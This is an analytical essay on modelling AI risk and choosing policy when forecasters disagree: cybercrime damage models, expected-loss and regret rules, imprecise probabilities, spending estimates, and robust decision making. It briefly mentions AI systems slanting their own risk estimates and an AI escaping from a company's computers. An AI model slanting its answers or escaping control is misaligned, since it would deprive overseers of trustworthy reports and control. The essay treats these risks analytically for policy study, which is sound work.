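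The choice of scenarios raises the Lucretius problem again. The modellers preferred attacks that have been common in the past. They concede that this biases the set against entirely new ones, but think the bias is acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months. Stories like those proposed by Carpenter and colleagues could add new kinds of attack, but these would have no baseline. If nobody has ever tried an attack, the number of attackers without AI is zero, and any percentage increase leaves it at zero, so experts would have to guess the number of attackers directly.

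### What 22 experts made of risk modelling

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It reviews five research traditions and finds that none is sufficient alone.

| Tradition | What it offers | Why it falls short for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | Diagrams, first used on a large scale for nuclear reactors in 1975, that trace an accident through its stages | Engineers have to know in advance what can fail |
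| Analysis of catastrophic AI risk | Accounts of how AI could cause a disaster | Few have probabilities |
| Cybersecurity risk | Estimates of how often attacks happen and what they cost | It assumes human attackers whose abilities change slowly |
| Bayesian networks | Diagrams of causes whose probabilities analysts can update | Experts struggle to supply all the probabilities |
| Red lines | Limits nobody may cross, as in weapons treaties | Most are in words, such as "meaningful uplift" |

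The paper then compares SaferAI's method with the one in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). People who had worked on each method helped write the comparison, so it is well informed but not neutral. SaferAI's method follows individual attacks and estimates the damage. The other method uses one Bayesian network for the whole system, including defences, to estimate the probability that a threat crosses a threshold at which a government would act, for example by pausing the release of a model.

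A Bayesian network has the clear advantage of including defences. But a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of those causes. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain a loop, in which an effect feeds back into its own cause, so it can't directly represent AI that improves AI, the central process in *AI 2027*.

The participants disagreed about how much detail a model needs. More stages can make it more realistic, but many doubted that the data justify them, and a detailed model built on guesses can seem more accurate than it is. Each additional quantity may also depend on the others. Five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45, but most current models treat all the quantities as independent.

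That simplification can cause large errors. Suppose half of all attackers use an AI that passes each of five stages 90 per cent of the time, and the other half use one that passes each stage 10 per cent of the time. The average success rate at each stage is 50 per cent.

Treating the stages as independent: 0.5⁵ ≈ 3 per cent

Calculating each half separately: 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30 per cent

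SaferAI avoids part of this problem by first assuming a set level of AI capability, then asking how likely each stage is to succeed if the previous one did.

Participants also had mixed views of simulated experts. Some worried that the approach is new and hasn't been shown to be accurate. Interest in testing whether it could stand in for human experts was still strong, because few people know both AI and, say, biological weapons, and consulting them is expensive. Skilled human forecasters might be a partial substitute, but it is unclear how well they would judge such technical questions. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI to estimate the danger of AI is circular, and that a more capable system might slant its answers. The workshop reached no agreement on how often to update a model, although most participants wanted updates after important news, such as the release of a much stronger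 AI, and not only on a fixed schedule.

Participants came closer to agreement on using several models for the same risk. Two models may give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank the same protective measure first, and that ranking is often what a government needs to know. Many participants also regarded current results as lower bounds, because the models cover only part of what could go wrong. A lower bound can help a government decide which danger to tackle first, but it can't show that an AI system is safe enough to release.

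### Running one model in several scenarios

Risk models look well suited to scenarios that share no model of progress, because they take a capability level as given and don't require predicting when AI will reach it. An analyst could run the ransomware model with weak AI for a scenario in which progress stalls and with strong AI for one in which it accelerates.

Capability is only one of the inputs. Murray and colleagues left out new defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assume attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI. Both assumptions may be correct in one scenario and wrong in another. Suppose the AI is equally capable in two futures. In the first, businesses use it to repair their own software, and the chance of a successful attack falls to 4 per cent. In the second, defences stay as they are and easy access to AI triples the number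 of criminal groups.

Better defences: 12 × 200 × 0.04 × $0.9 million ≈ $86 million

More attackers: 36 × 200 × 0.11 × $0.9 million ≈ $713 million

The damage differs by a factor of eight at the same level of capability, and in the first future it is lower than it was without AI. An analyst who changed only the test score between scenarios would miss this. The analyst should ask the experts for separate estimates for each scenario, including how quickly defenders adopt AI and who has access to it. That multiplies the work, and experts already spend up to a month working part-time on one model.

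Some scenarios need a different model. In *AI 2027*, the greatest danger comes from the AI itself, so counting criminals and their attempts helps little. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control too, but have tested it mainly on cybercrime. They don't claim it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as job market disruption. The gradual handover of decisions to AI in hospitals and banks is one such harm. A low risk estimate from the ransomware model is therefore not evidence that either of these futures is safe.

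### False authority

Critics of such models object that a number looks like a measurement even when it began as a guess. An official who reads "240 million dollars" may not ask whether it came from police records or from a chatbot told to answer as a security expert. People who quote the number also tend to leave out the warnings about its uncertainty. The objection matters more now that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced systems to model their risks with "state of the art" methods, without defining the term.

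The modellers reply that verbal estimates rest on the same guesses without stating them. Nobody can show that a company was wrong to write that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, but if a model predicts a tenfold increase and the damage stays flat, someone has to review the model. With numbers for each stage, two experts can also see that they agree about, say, the cost of an attack but disagree about the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues add that aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop their methods. US aviation rules now require that failures which would bring down an aircraft occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

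This is a good reply for ransomware, where victims and insurers report losses every year. It is much weaker for catastrophes that have never happened, because no record could prove an estimate wrong. Jackson and colleagues accept that nobody can validate such a model, and that waiting for the evidence would defeat its purpose. They suggest testing parts of it instead. Researchers can give novices access to an AI, measure how much further they get with a difficult task, and compare the result with the model's estimate for that stage. They can also vary each input to see which guesses matter. If doubling the number of attackers hardly changes the result, an error in that number matters little, but if the result changes a great deal, a report should give it for both numbers.

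## Which choice is best when the probabilities are disputed?

People who disagree about the future can still agree on what to do. Ada, Ben and Cleo, the three invented forecasters whose opinions were pooled earlier, put the chance of recursive self-improvement at 1, 20 and 60 per cent. Suppose their government can let AI development continue, let it continue with safeguards and a stopping rule ready, or pause it now. The table gives the loss from each option in each scenario.

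| | Stall | Steady gains | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Prepare | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Pause | 30 | 30 | 40 |

The numbers are invented and measure harm from AI and missed benefits on one scale. Preparing causes a small loss in the two milder scenarios and prevents much of the damage under self-improvement. Pausing always causes a loss of at least 30 because people go without useful products. The loss is 40 under self-improvement because some foreign developers continue.

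### Expected losses

Ben gives the three scenarios probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so his expected loss from preparing is

0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 12 + 0.2 × 60 = 20.2

The same calculation for the other forecasters and both pools gives these results:

| | Continue | Prepare | Pause | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3.9 | 7.6 | 30.1 | Continue |
| Ben | 26.0 | 20.2 | 32.0 | Prepare |
| Cleo | 63.5 | 40.5 | 36.0 | Pause |
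| Linear pool | 31.1 | 22.7 | 32.7 | Prepare |
| Geometric pool | 21.1 | 17.4 | 31.5 | Prepare |

Each forecaster favours a different option, but preparing is best under either pool, so the government doesn't have to decide which formula is right. Preparing is also a tolerable compromise. Ada estimates that it is 3.7 worse than continuing, her favourite, while pausing is 26.2 worse. Cleo estimates that preparing is 4.5 worse than pausing, her favourite, while continuing is 27.5 worse.

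### Where the best option changes

Let p be the probability of self-improvement. Preparing saves 40 compared with continuing if self-improvement happens, but costs 2 more under steady gains and 5 more in a stall. If steady gains are the only alternative, the two options are equally good when

40p = 2(1 − p), so p = 2/42 ≈ 5 per cent

If a stall is the only alternative to self-improvement, they are equally good when the probability of self-improvement is 5/45, or about 11 per cent. Compared with preparing, pausing reduces the loss by another 20 if self-improvement happens, but increases it by 18 under steady gains and by 25 in a stall. Pausing therefore becomes the best option at a probability of self-improvement between 47 per cent (18/38, if steady gains are the only alternative) and 56 per cent (25/45, if a stall is).

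Anyone who puts the probability of self-improvement between 11 and 47 per cent should therefore prepare, however they divide the remaining probability. Two officials whose estimates are 12 and 45 per cent differ by almost a factor of four, but both should prepare, so they can act without first agreeing on the probability. Forecasters may also find it easier to judge whether a probability is above 11 per cent than to give an exact figure.

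These limits depend on the losses as well as the probabilities. If continuing under self-improvement led to a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, preparing would beat continuing once the probability of self-improvement exceeded 2/942 to 5/945, or 0.2 to 0.5 per cent. Even Ada, who puts that probability at 1 per cent, would then prepare. But this assumes that the safeguards still limit the loss to 60. If the losses under self-improvement were ten times as large for every option, pausing would beat preparing above a probability of 8 to 11 per cent, and Ben would want to pause.

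The main weakness of choosing by expected loss is that the decision can depend on a probability too small for anyone to estimate reliably. If someone puts the loss from continuing at a million units, a probability of a few in a million is enough to change the decision.

### Rules that need no probabilities

Decision theorists have long studied rules that use only the table. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared several of them by their mathematical properties. The worst-case rule is to pick the option whose largest loss is smallest. The largest losses are 100 for continuing, 60 for preparing and 40 for pausing, so under this rule the government should pause. The rule's defect is that it ignores everything except each option's worst result, so it would favour pausing even if self-improvement had one chance in a billion and the loss from pausing were 39 in both other scenarios.

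The regret rule compares each option with the best one for the scenario that occurs. Subtracting the lowest loss in each column (0, 10 and 40, respectively) from every loss in that column gives the regrets.

| | Stall | Steady gains | Self-improvement | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Prepare | 5 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Pause | 30 | 20 | 0 | 30 |

Preparing has the smallest maximum regret, but adding an option that nobody wants can change this. Suppose someone adds a permanent worldwide ban, with losses of 100, 100 and 20. The lowest loss under self-improvement is now 20, so the maximum regret from preparing rises to 40, while the maximum regret from pausing stays at 30. Pausing now has the smallest maximum regret, although the ban itself has a maximum regret of 100. A lobbyist who wants a pause could exploit this by proposing a more extreme option.

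Satisficing means accepting any option that is good enough. If the government can bear a loss of up to 60, preparing and pausing both pass. At a limit of 50, only pausing passes, and at 35 no option does. The result therefore depends mostly on the choice of limit. As in Helgeson's Boston example, a pass-or-fail limit also treats very different cases as the same, so at a limit of 60, losses of 61 and 1,000 would count as equal failures.

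*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) applies worst-case reasoning to a regulator who doesn't know what an AI company has learned privately, or how much more willing than society the company is to gamble. It proves that the regulator gets the best guarantee by capping how fast the company can scale up and adjusting the cap as the regulator learns more. At worst, the company knows nothing extra and goes as fast as the cap allows, which is what the regulator would have chosen itself. If the company goes slower, society does at least as well. But the proof assumes that the company and the regulator start with the same probability that the technology is dangerous, so it doesn't apply when they dispute that probability.

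### Sets of probabilities

A government using imprecise probabilities keeps all three forecasts as a set instead of pooling them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion and the whole committee represents one person's beliefs.

The classic argument for using a range of probabilities instead of a single number involves an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than blue. They would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of probabilities fits both. People seem to be avoiding bets with unknown odds. A range of probabilities for blue, from zero to two thirds,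 can represent those unknown odds.

A set of probabilities needs its own decision rule, and Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares six. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains one of them, maximality, as preferring one option to another only if every distribution in the set favours it. Ada, Ben and Cleo don't agree on any pair of options, so maximality permits all three options, which reflects their disagreement but doesn't help anyone choose. If the forecasters narrowed their probability range for self-improvement to between 12 and 45 per cent, maximality would permit only preparing.

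Stricter rules can exclude a good compromise. One of them, E-admissibility, permits only options that are best under at least one distribution in the set. Preparing is best for neither Ada nor Cleo, so if Ben left the committee, the rule would forbid it, even though it is the only option that both of them consider nearly as good as their favourite. Adding all the mixtures of Ada's and Cleo's forecasts to the set would make preparing permissible, because it is best under an even mixture. Another rule, Γ-maximin, takes the highest expected loss that any forecaster gives for each option and chooses the option for which this is lowest. It favours pausing, because Cleo's figure of 36 is lower than her figures for the other two. In practice, this gives the most worried forecaster control of the decision.

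Being undecided is different from being indifferent. If the government were indifferent between continuing and pausing, making the pause one unit better would be enough to decide in its favor. But Ada and Cleo are each more than 26 units from indifference, in opposite directions, so they would still disagree after that change.

A common objection to imprecise probabilities is that they let people turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose one bet pays 15 dollars if an event doesn't happen and loses 10 if it does, and another bet has the reverse terms. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5 dollars. But someone whose probability for the event ranges from 10 to 80 per cent may refuse each bet, because each has an expected loss at some probabilities in that range. A ministry that judges policies one at a time could make the same mistake by rejecting two that would be safe together.

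### What better information is worth

If the government could learn which scenario was coming, it would continue in the first two and pause under self-improvement. With the linear pool's probabilities, its expected loss would be

0.317 × 0 + 0.413 × 10 + 0.27 × 40 = 14.9

Without that knowledge, the government's best option is to prepare, at 22.7 units. The difference of about 7.8 units is the value of perfect information, which is the most any study could be worth to this decision. About 5.4 of those units come from the self-improvement scenario, where the government would prepare when it should pause.

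Real studies can be wrong, so they are worth much less. Suppose a study gives a warning 80 per cent of the time if self-improvement is coming and 20 per cent of the time otherwise. A warning would raise the probability of self-improvement from 27 to 60 per cent, and the government should then pause. Without a warning, the probability would fall to 8 per cent, and preparing would still be best. The study is worth about 1.2 units on average, all of it from cases where there is a warning. If waiting for the result would lose more than that, the government should act without it.

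The value of perfect information also depends on whose probabilities the government uses. It is 0.6 units by Ada's forecast and 8.5 by Cleo's, so people who disagree about AI will also disagree about how much to spend on studying it.

### Futures in which action matters more

Planners sometimes give a scenario more weight than its probability suggests because their choices make more difference there. Ben can do this by multiplying the probability of each scenario by the difference between continuing and preparing:

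Stall: 0.2 × 5 = 1

Steady gains: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

Self-improvement: 0.2 × 40 = 8

Self-improvement has a 20 per cent chance but accounts for 78 per cent of what is at stake in this choice, so Ben should spend most of his effort on getting that part of the analysis right. By the same reasoning, a scenario in which catastrophe happens whatever anyone does should have no weight in the choice, however likely it is.

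Planners risk counting the stakes twice. If Ben treated self-improvement's 78 per cent share of the stakes as its probability and put that back into the table, he would pause, which is the worst of the three options under his real forecast. There is also the practical objection that the benefit of acting is hardest to estimate in scenarios nobody has experienced, and people who work on a problem may overrate how much they can do about it. If the safeguards would save only 5 units instead of 40, self-improvement would account for less than a third of the stakes.

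### How much to spend on reducing the risk

The economist Charles Jones combines probability and the effect of action in a published estimate. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, derives the ratio of the best level of safety spending to consumption:

spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The ratio is 1.8 per cent with cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 per cent for the risk of extinction, and 180 years of consumption for the value of an average American's remaining life. A 10 per cent risk with an effectiveness of 0.001 would justify the same spending.

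In Jones's full model, the effectiveness of spending can change as spending rises. In the baseline, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The baseline also assumes that people care only about their own lives. The table shows the best share of GDP to spend each year and how that share changes when a single assumption is changed.

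| Assumption | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| People also value a future population as large as today's | 29.5% |

For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending against catastrophes, without appeal to the distant future.

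Jones then ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was very small or hard to reduce. The average depends on the ranges Jones chose, and allowing a risk of up to 10 per cent raises it to 20.7 per cent. A government also has to pick one amount before it knows which run resembles reality, and the average of the best amounts isn't necessarily the best single amount. The simulations still give a good reason to spend something, since spending at least 1 per cent of GDP was worthwhile in 65 per cent of them.

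### How much risk to accept

An earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks when the benefits of AI justify the danger. In its simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending humanity. Society should keep using it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the risk:

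10 / 1 = 10

In the United States, a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption today, and this value rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on how much they gain from extra wealth. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the value reaches 10, the threshold at which society should stop. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If wellbeing instead approaches a ceiling, as many economists assume, society should stop after about four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the threshold is 5, which is below today's value, so society should stop at once in either case.

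Two people can agree on every probability and still reach opposite decisions because they value wealth differently. Medical progress matters even more. In a second model, where the whole risk comes at once and wellbeing has a ceiling, the acceptable risk is 2 to 5 per cent if AI only makes people richer, and 26 to 29 per cent if it also halves the death rate.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the medical benefits much further. The philosopher assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept their death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy if the risk x of killing everyone satisfies

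(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97 per cent

If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom's later models allow for waiting while safety improves. The best delay is usually under ten years. It is longest when safety research makes moderate to slow progress, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is fast and achieves too little if it is very slow.

The 97 per cent figure shows when average life expectancy rises, not how much risk is acceptable. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation and doesn't claim to give a complete evaluation. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's more lasting point is that going without superintelligence is not a safe baseline, because 170,000 people die every day. Someone who accepts this would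 raise the losses from a long pause well above 30 in the invented table.

### When nobody knows how much safety research helps

A pause is worth more if researchers use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year, so that a rival doesn't catch up. The regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is.

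In Gan's example, full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. To stay below the ceiling, researchers must make the last system about 57 times safer than it would be without their work. At the assumed productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months with all of the company's computing power. Development can last 18 + 12 = 30 months, so the regulator can keep both promises only if research is at least 17.2/30 = 57 per cent as productive as assumed. This is a minimum, because the company also needs computing power to build the AI.

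Gan's proposed policy puts safety research first and then repeats the original development schedule. Computing power has grown by then, so development needs a smaller share of it and safety research can continue alongside. When research is just productive enough for the policy to meet both its commitments, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent and customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. At the assumed productivity, another version of the policy has a smaller loss of 4.1 per cent.

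Gan doesn't combine the risk and the lost services into one loss, so readers with different values can use the same results. But the inputs are judgements, mostly from the AI Futures Project, and the results are sensitive to them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which uses a similar model, assumes that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. Varying that judgement alone makes the remaining risk under one of its policies range from 43 to 58 per cent.

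### The cost of each error

Some decisions have to be made without usable numbers. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a treaty to halt work towards superintelligence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this proposal to test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand what they are deciding. It sets out what happens if governments choose wrongly. If they refuse the treaty and the book is right, humanity dies out. If they sign and the book is wrong, they lose economic, medical, scientific and military benefits, and may fall behind countries that don't sign.

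This is enough for a rough threshold. Suppose p is the probability that AI would kill everyone without the treaty and that the treaty would prevent it. If extinction is 100 times as bad as losing the benefits, signing is better when

100p > 1 − p, so p > 1/101 ≈ 1 per cent

The ratio of 100 is invented, and Barrett and colleagues give neither losses nor probabilities. They note that governments could reverse either choice, by leaving the treaty or by signing it later. But the choices are not equally reversible, because governments can sign later only if the catastrophe hasn't happened yet.

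The p in the threshold is also the probability that several claims are all true. Barrett and colleagues break the book's argument into four: that current methods can produce superintelligence, that it won't share human goals, that it could overpower people, and that the first fatal failure would be final. The case for signing also requires that a treaty is the best response and that governments need it now, two claims they find the book argues for far less fully. If each of the six claims had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, p would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent.

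### When the table itself is in dispute

Barrett and colleagues also show how much the treaty decision depends on its framing. The proposal leaves out catastrophes people could cause with weaker AI, steps one country could take alone, and new training methods that might produce safer systems. Adding any of these would change the table's rows or columns, and no decision rule determines which rows and columns belong there.

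The losses in the invented table are also open to dispute. A supporter of *AI as Normal Technology* might raise the loss for a pause under steady gains from 30 to 50, arguing that a pause would leave the world dependent on a few suppliers. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reject the loss of 60 for preparing, since they don't expect safeguards to control a superintelligence. With the linear pool's probabilities, preparing remains the best option until that loss reaches about 91. If the loss is 100, preparing is never better than continuing and is worse in two of the three scenarios, so every rule that compares the options fairly would eliminate it.

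The government would then have to choose between continuing and pausing, and pausing would be better only if the chance of self-improvement exceeded 25 to 33 per cent. At the pooled forecast of 27 per cent, continuing has the lower expected loss, 31.1 against 32.7. A government that adopted the pessimists' view of safeguards but kept the pooled forecast would therefore reject the pause that the pessimists want.

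## What does testing a policy against many futures add?

A table of losses gives each policy one number per scenario, and people who disagree about AI will dispute the numbers. Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed, replaces these single numbers with a computer model. Analysts run each policy through the model thousands of times under different assumptions and look for the conditions in which the policy fails. Planners in other fields have used the method for years, but almost nobody has tried it on frontier AI.

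### How robust decision making works

Most analysis starts from a best estimate of the future. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends robust decision making when nobody can make a good estimate. Analysts begin by listing the uncertainties that nobody involved controls, the policy options, the relationships that link both to outcomes, and the measures of success.

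The analysts then run each policy in many futures, each a different set of assumptions about the uncertainties. RAND uses statistical tools to find and briefly describe the conditions in which a policy performs poorly. This step is called scenario discovery because the analysis produces the scenarios, whereas the UK government writes its scenarios before testing anything. The analysts revise the policy to address its failures and run it again.

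In a small invented example, a regulator tests the most advanced AI systems once a year for early signs of a dangerous ability. Once the regulator finds a sign, companies need time to build safeguards. In the worst case the sign appears just after a test, and the regulator finds it a year later. The policy fails if the dangerous ability arrives before the safeguards are ready, which happens when

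12 + building time > warning time

The warning time runs from the early sign to the dangerous ability. The analyst tries building times from 1 to 10 months in one-month steps, and warning times from 3 to 30 months in three-month steps. This gives 100 futures, and the policy fails in 52 of them.

The analyst now looks for a simple condition that describes the failures, such as "the warning time is 15 months or less". The policy fails in 47 of the 50 futures that meet this condition (94 per cent), and those 47 make up 90 per cent of all failures. Building safeguards faster wouldn't solve the problem, because the policy would fail in 40 futures even if companies always built them in one month.

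If the regulator tests every three months instead, the number of failures drops to 22. Most of these now occur when the warning time is nine months or less and the building time is at least four months, so faster building is now more useful. If companies also halve the building time by doing part of the work in advance, the policy fails in 14 futures, including all ten in which the warning time is only three months. For those ten, the regulator needs a different policy, such as requiring safeguards before any sign appears.

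Real studies have far more uncertainties, so a computer searches for the description. A common algorithm starts with the full range of every uncertainty. It repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one end of a range, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining futures. The analyst stops cutting when further cuts would exclude too many of the failures.

The share of futures in which a policy fails depends on the ranges the analyst chose, so a policy that fails in 22 of 100 futures doesn't necessarily have a 22 per cent chance of failing. Adding warning times of 33 to 60 months would add 100 futures with no failures and halve the share to 11 per cent. The regulator still has to judge whether short warning times are likely enough to justify more frequent tests, but that question is much narrower than how AI will develop, and past AI systems offer some evidence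 on it.

### The Colorado River and the IPCC

The Colorado River supplies water to seven US states, which worked with the federal Bureau of Reclamation on a study of the next 50 years. RAND joined the study team in January 2012. According to Coyote Gulch's *Rand, Justice, Infrastructure, and Environment* (2013), which reposts RAND's summary, the researchers looked for future conditions in which the basin could not deliver the required water. They also built a tool for combining measures into packages and tested the packages in thousands of futures.

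The best package depended on the assumptions, but Water Politics reported that a few measures helped under all of them. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) lists saving water in cities and on farms, and removing salt from groundwater. Other measures, such as desalinating seawater and storing water underground, involved more trade-offs but could help in futures that call for more investment. The states could therefore start on the first group without agreeing on a climate forecast.

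The study showed when saving water is not enough and what the alternatives cost. This was more distinctive than its case for saving water, which planners might have chosen to do anyway. The Bureau of Reclamation's *System Reliability Analysis and Evaluation of Options & Strategies* (2012) compares the cost of each package with how much it reduces the basin's vulnerability. It reports water quality, recreation and ecology separately, so people who value them differently can use the same results.

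The IPCC assesses other people's research and doesn't choose policies, but it has adopted some of the same ideas. Lempert and colleagues trace the change through its reports. In the first, in 1990, the IPCC used four simple emissions scenarios and expected uncertainty about the climate to shrink. In the third, in 2001, it sorted climate risks into five categories because no single number could represent them all. Its current definition of risk includes cases where the probabilities are disputed or unknown.

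Lempert and colleagues argue that when policy has to wait for an agreed prediction, experts have an incentive to understate their uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues would rather help people agree on what to do, which is often easier than agreeing on the facts. Lempert works at RAND, so this is a sympathetic account, but governments do use the method. Costa Rica, for example, used it to evaluate its pledge under the Paris climate agreement.

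### What exists for AI

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes robust decision making for frontier AI. Mengesha argues that plans based on disputed forecasts lead either to gridlock, because the parties can't agree on the assumptions, or to overconfidence. AI companies' safety policies are good at controlling what each company releases, but they lack plans for cases that don't fit their categories, such as an AI that escapes from a company's computers but fails to improve itself.

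Mengesha's main proposal is a public register of responses. An authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file what they would do in each one, what would make them act and what resources they would commit. The authority could then find gaps and incompatible plans before a crisis. Companies might have to put up money that they would lose if they broke their promises. The register would need no computer model, which makes it easier to start, but it couldn't show whether the promised responses would work. Mengesha also expects companies to resist, because precise commitments limit their freedom.

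Other writers recommend simulation more generally. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls it one of the most underused tools in AI governance. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) describes how some combinations of education measures made students take longer to finish their degrees without reducing dropouts. An AI regulator that judges each rule separately could miss a similar combined effect.

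Tests of AI policy have so far used only parts of the method. CFG's *AI Preparedness* selects twenty policy options for Europe by considering how they would perform in CFG's five scenarios. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) treats the race to human-level AI as a series of mathematical games and works out what the players would probably do.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses generative AI, and argues that an analysis on this scale would otherwise be prohibitively expensive. Language models can quickly describe the effects of many policies. But robust decision making requires analysts to list the causal relationships behind a result and change them one at a time, and they can't do that with a language model's answers.

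No one seems to have fully applied robust decision making to frontier AI yet, with thousands of runs and a search for the conditions under which a policy fails. Ziosi and colleagues include it among several techniques whose suitability for frontier AI is "largely untested".

### What to do without an agreed model

The list of relationships is the hardest of the four to write for AI, because the parties have no shared model like those used in water planning. An analyst could run the AI Futures Model ten thousand times with different settings, but every run would include the assumption that critics dispute most, that AI will speed up AI research. The test would therefore be narrower than the number of runs suggests.

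Climate policy has had this problem too. Workman (2021) discusses models that combine the economy, energy and the climate. The models' scenarios for keeping warming below 2°C overwhelmingly depend on removing carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale. Workman attributes this partly to the models' failure to deal with deep uncertainty. A government that relied on them might therefore think it had fewer options than it does.

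When scenarios share no model, analysts can use several. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) describes a distinction drawn by Bankes, one of the RAND researchers behind the method. In consolidative modelling, analysts gather established knowledge into one model that can stand in for the real system. In exploratory modelling, they accept that many models are plausible and examine how the conclusions change from one to another. For AI, analysts would run every policy in each rival model and report each model's results separately.

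The models could have different causes and variables, but they would need to take the same policies as inputs and produce the same measures of success, such as deaths and lost income. The table shows what this would involve for the two best-known accounts.

| | Model based on *AI 2027* | Model based on *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Main uncertainties | How much AI speeds up AI research, how hard alignment is, how close rivals are | How fast each sector adopts AI, how often mistakes go unnoticed, how many suppliers there are |
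| Effect of limiting access to powerful AI | Fewer developers for governments to watch | Less competition, and more products with the same flaws |
| Effect of audits in hospitals and banks | Small | Fewer accidents |
| Work still to do | Add policies and harms to the AI Futures Model, which forecasts capabilities | Turn historical evidence and arguments into numbers |

Each side should build, or at least approve, the model of its own view, since an opponent might leave out the mechanism that the view's supporters consider decisive. *AI as Normal Technology* is skeptical of precise forecasts, so building a model would be a large job for its side, but they would only need to give a range of adoption speeds they consider plausible.

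Suppose limits on access fail in 20 per cent of runs of the first model and 60 per cent of runs of the second, while audits fail in 70 and 10 per cent. Both policies average 40 per cent, which obscures that access limits fail more often in the second model and audits in the first. The average is also meaningless because each percentage depends on the ranges its modellers chose. The separate results are more useful because analysts can use them to design a third policy to test, such as audits now with legal powers ready to limit access later. If that policy fails in 35 and 15 per cent of runs, its highest failure rate is lower than that of either original policy.

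Testing a policy against two rival models can't settle every dispute. If no policy does acceptably well under both, the government has to decide how seriously to take each model. Both models may also leave out the same thing, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips.

### Writing a policy into a story

People can also test a policy by hand. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges those who propose a policy to write a plausible, detailed story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone in the story has a reason to act differently.

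One of its examples is retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI. If AI can do all office work, the workers might move to manual jobs. The writer then has to say how many of those jobs exist and how soon AI will be able to do them too. Another example is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to either risk losing control of its AI or lose its lead to a Chinese rival two months behind. The AI Futures Project doubts that the law would make much difference at that point. It accepts that the law might help against other dangers, and that the law's supporters might find a different story more plausible.

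The method also exposed a gap in the AI Futures Project's own plans. In an early version of its next scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before AI had automated coding. The writers then noticed that much of the technology each country would need to check the other's compliance did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and made that work a higher priority in reality. A simulation that represented the agreement only as a probability of holding would not have revealed the missing technology.

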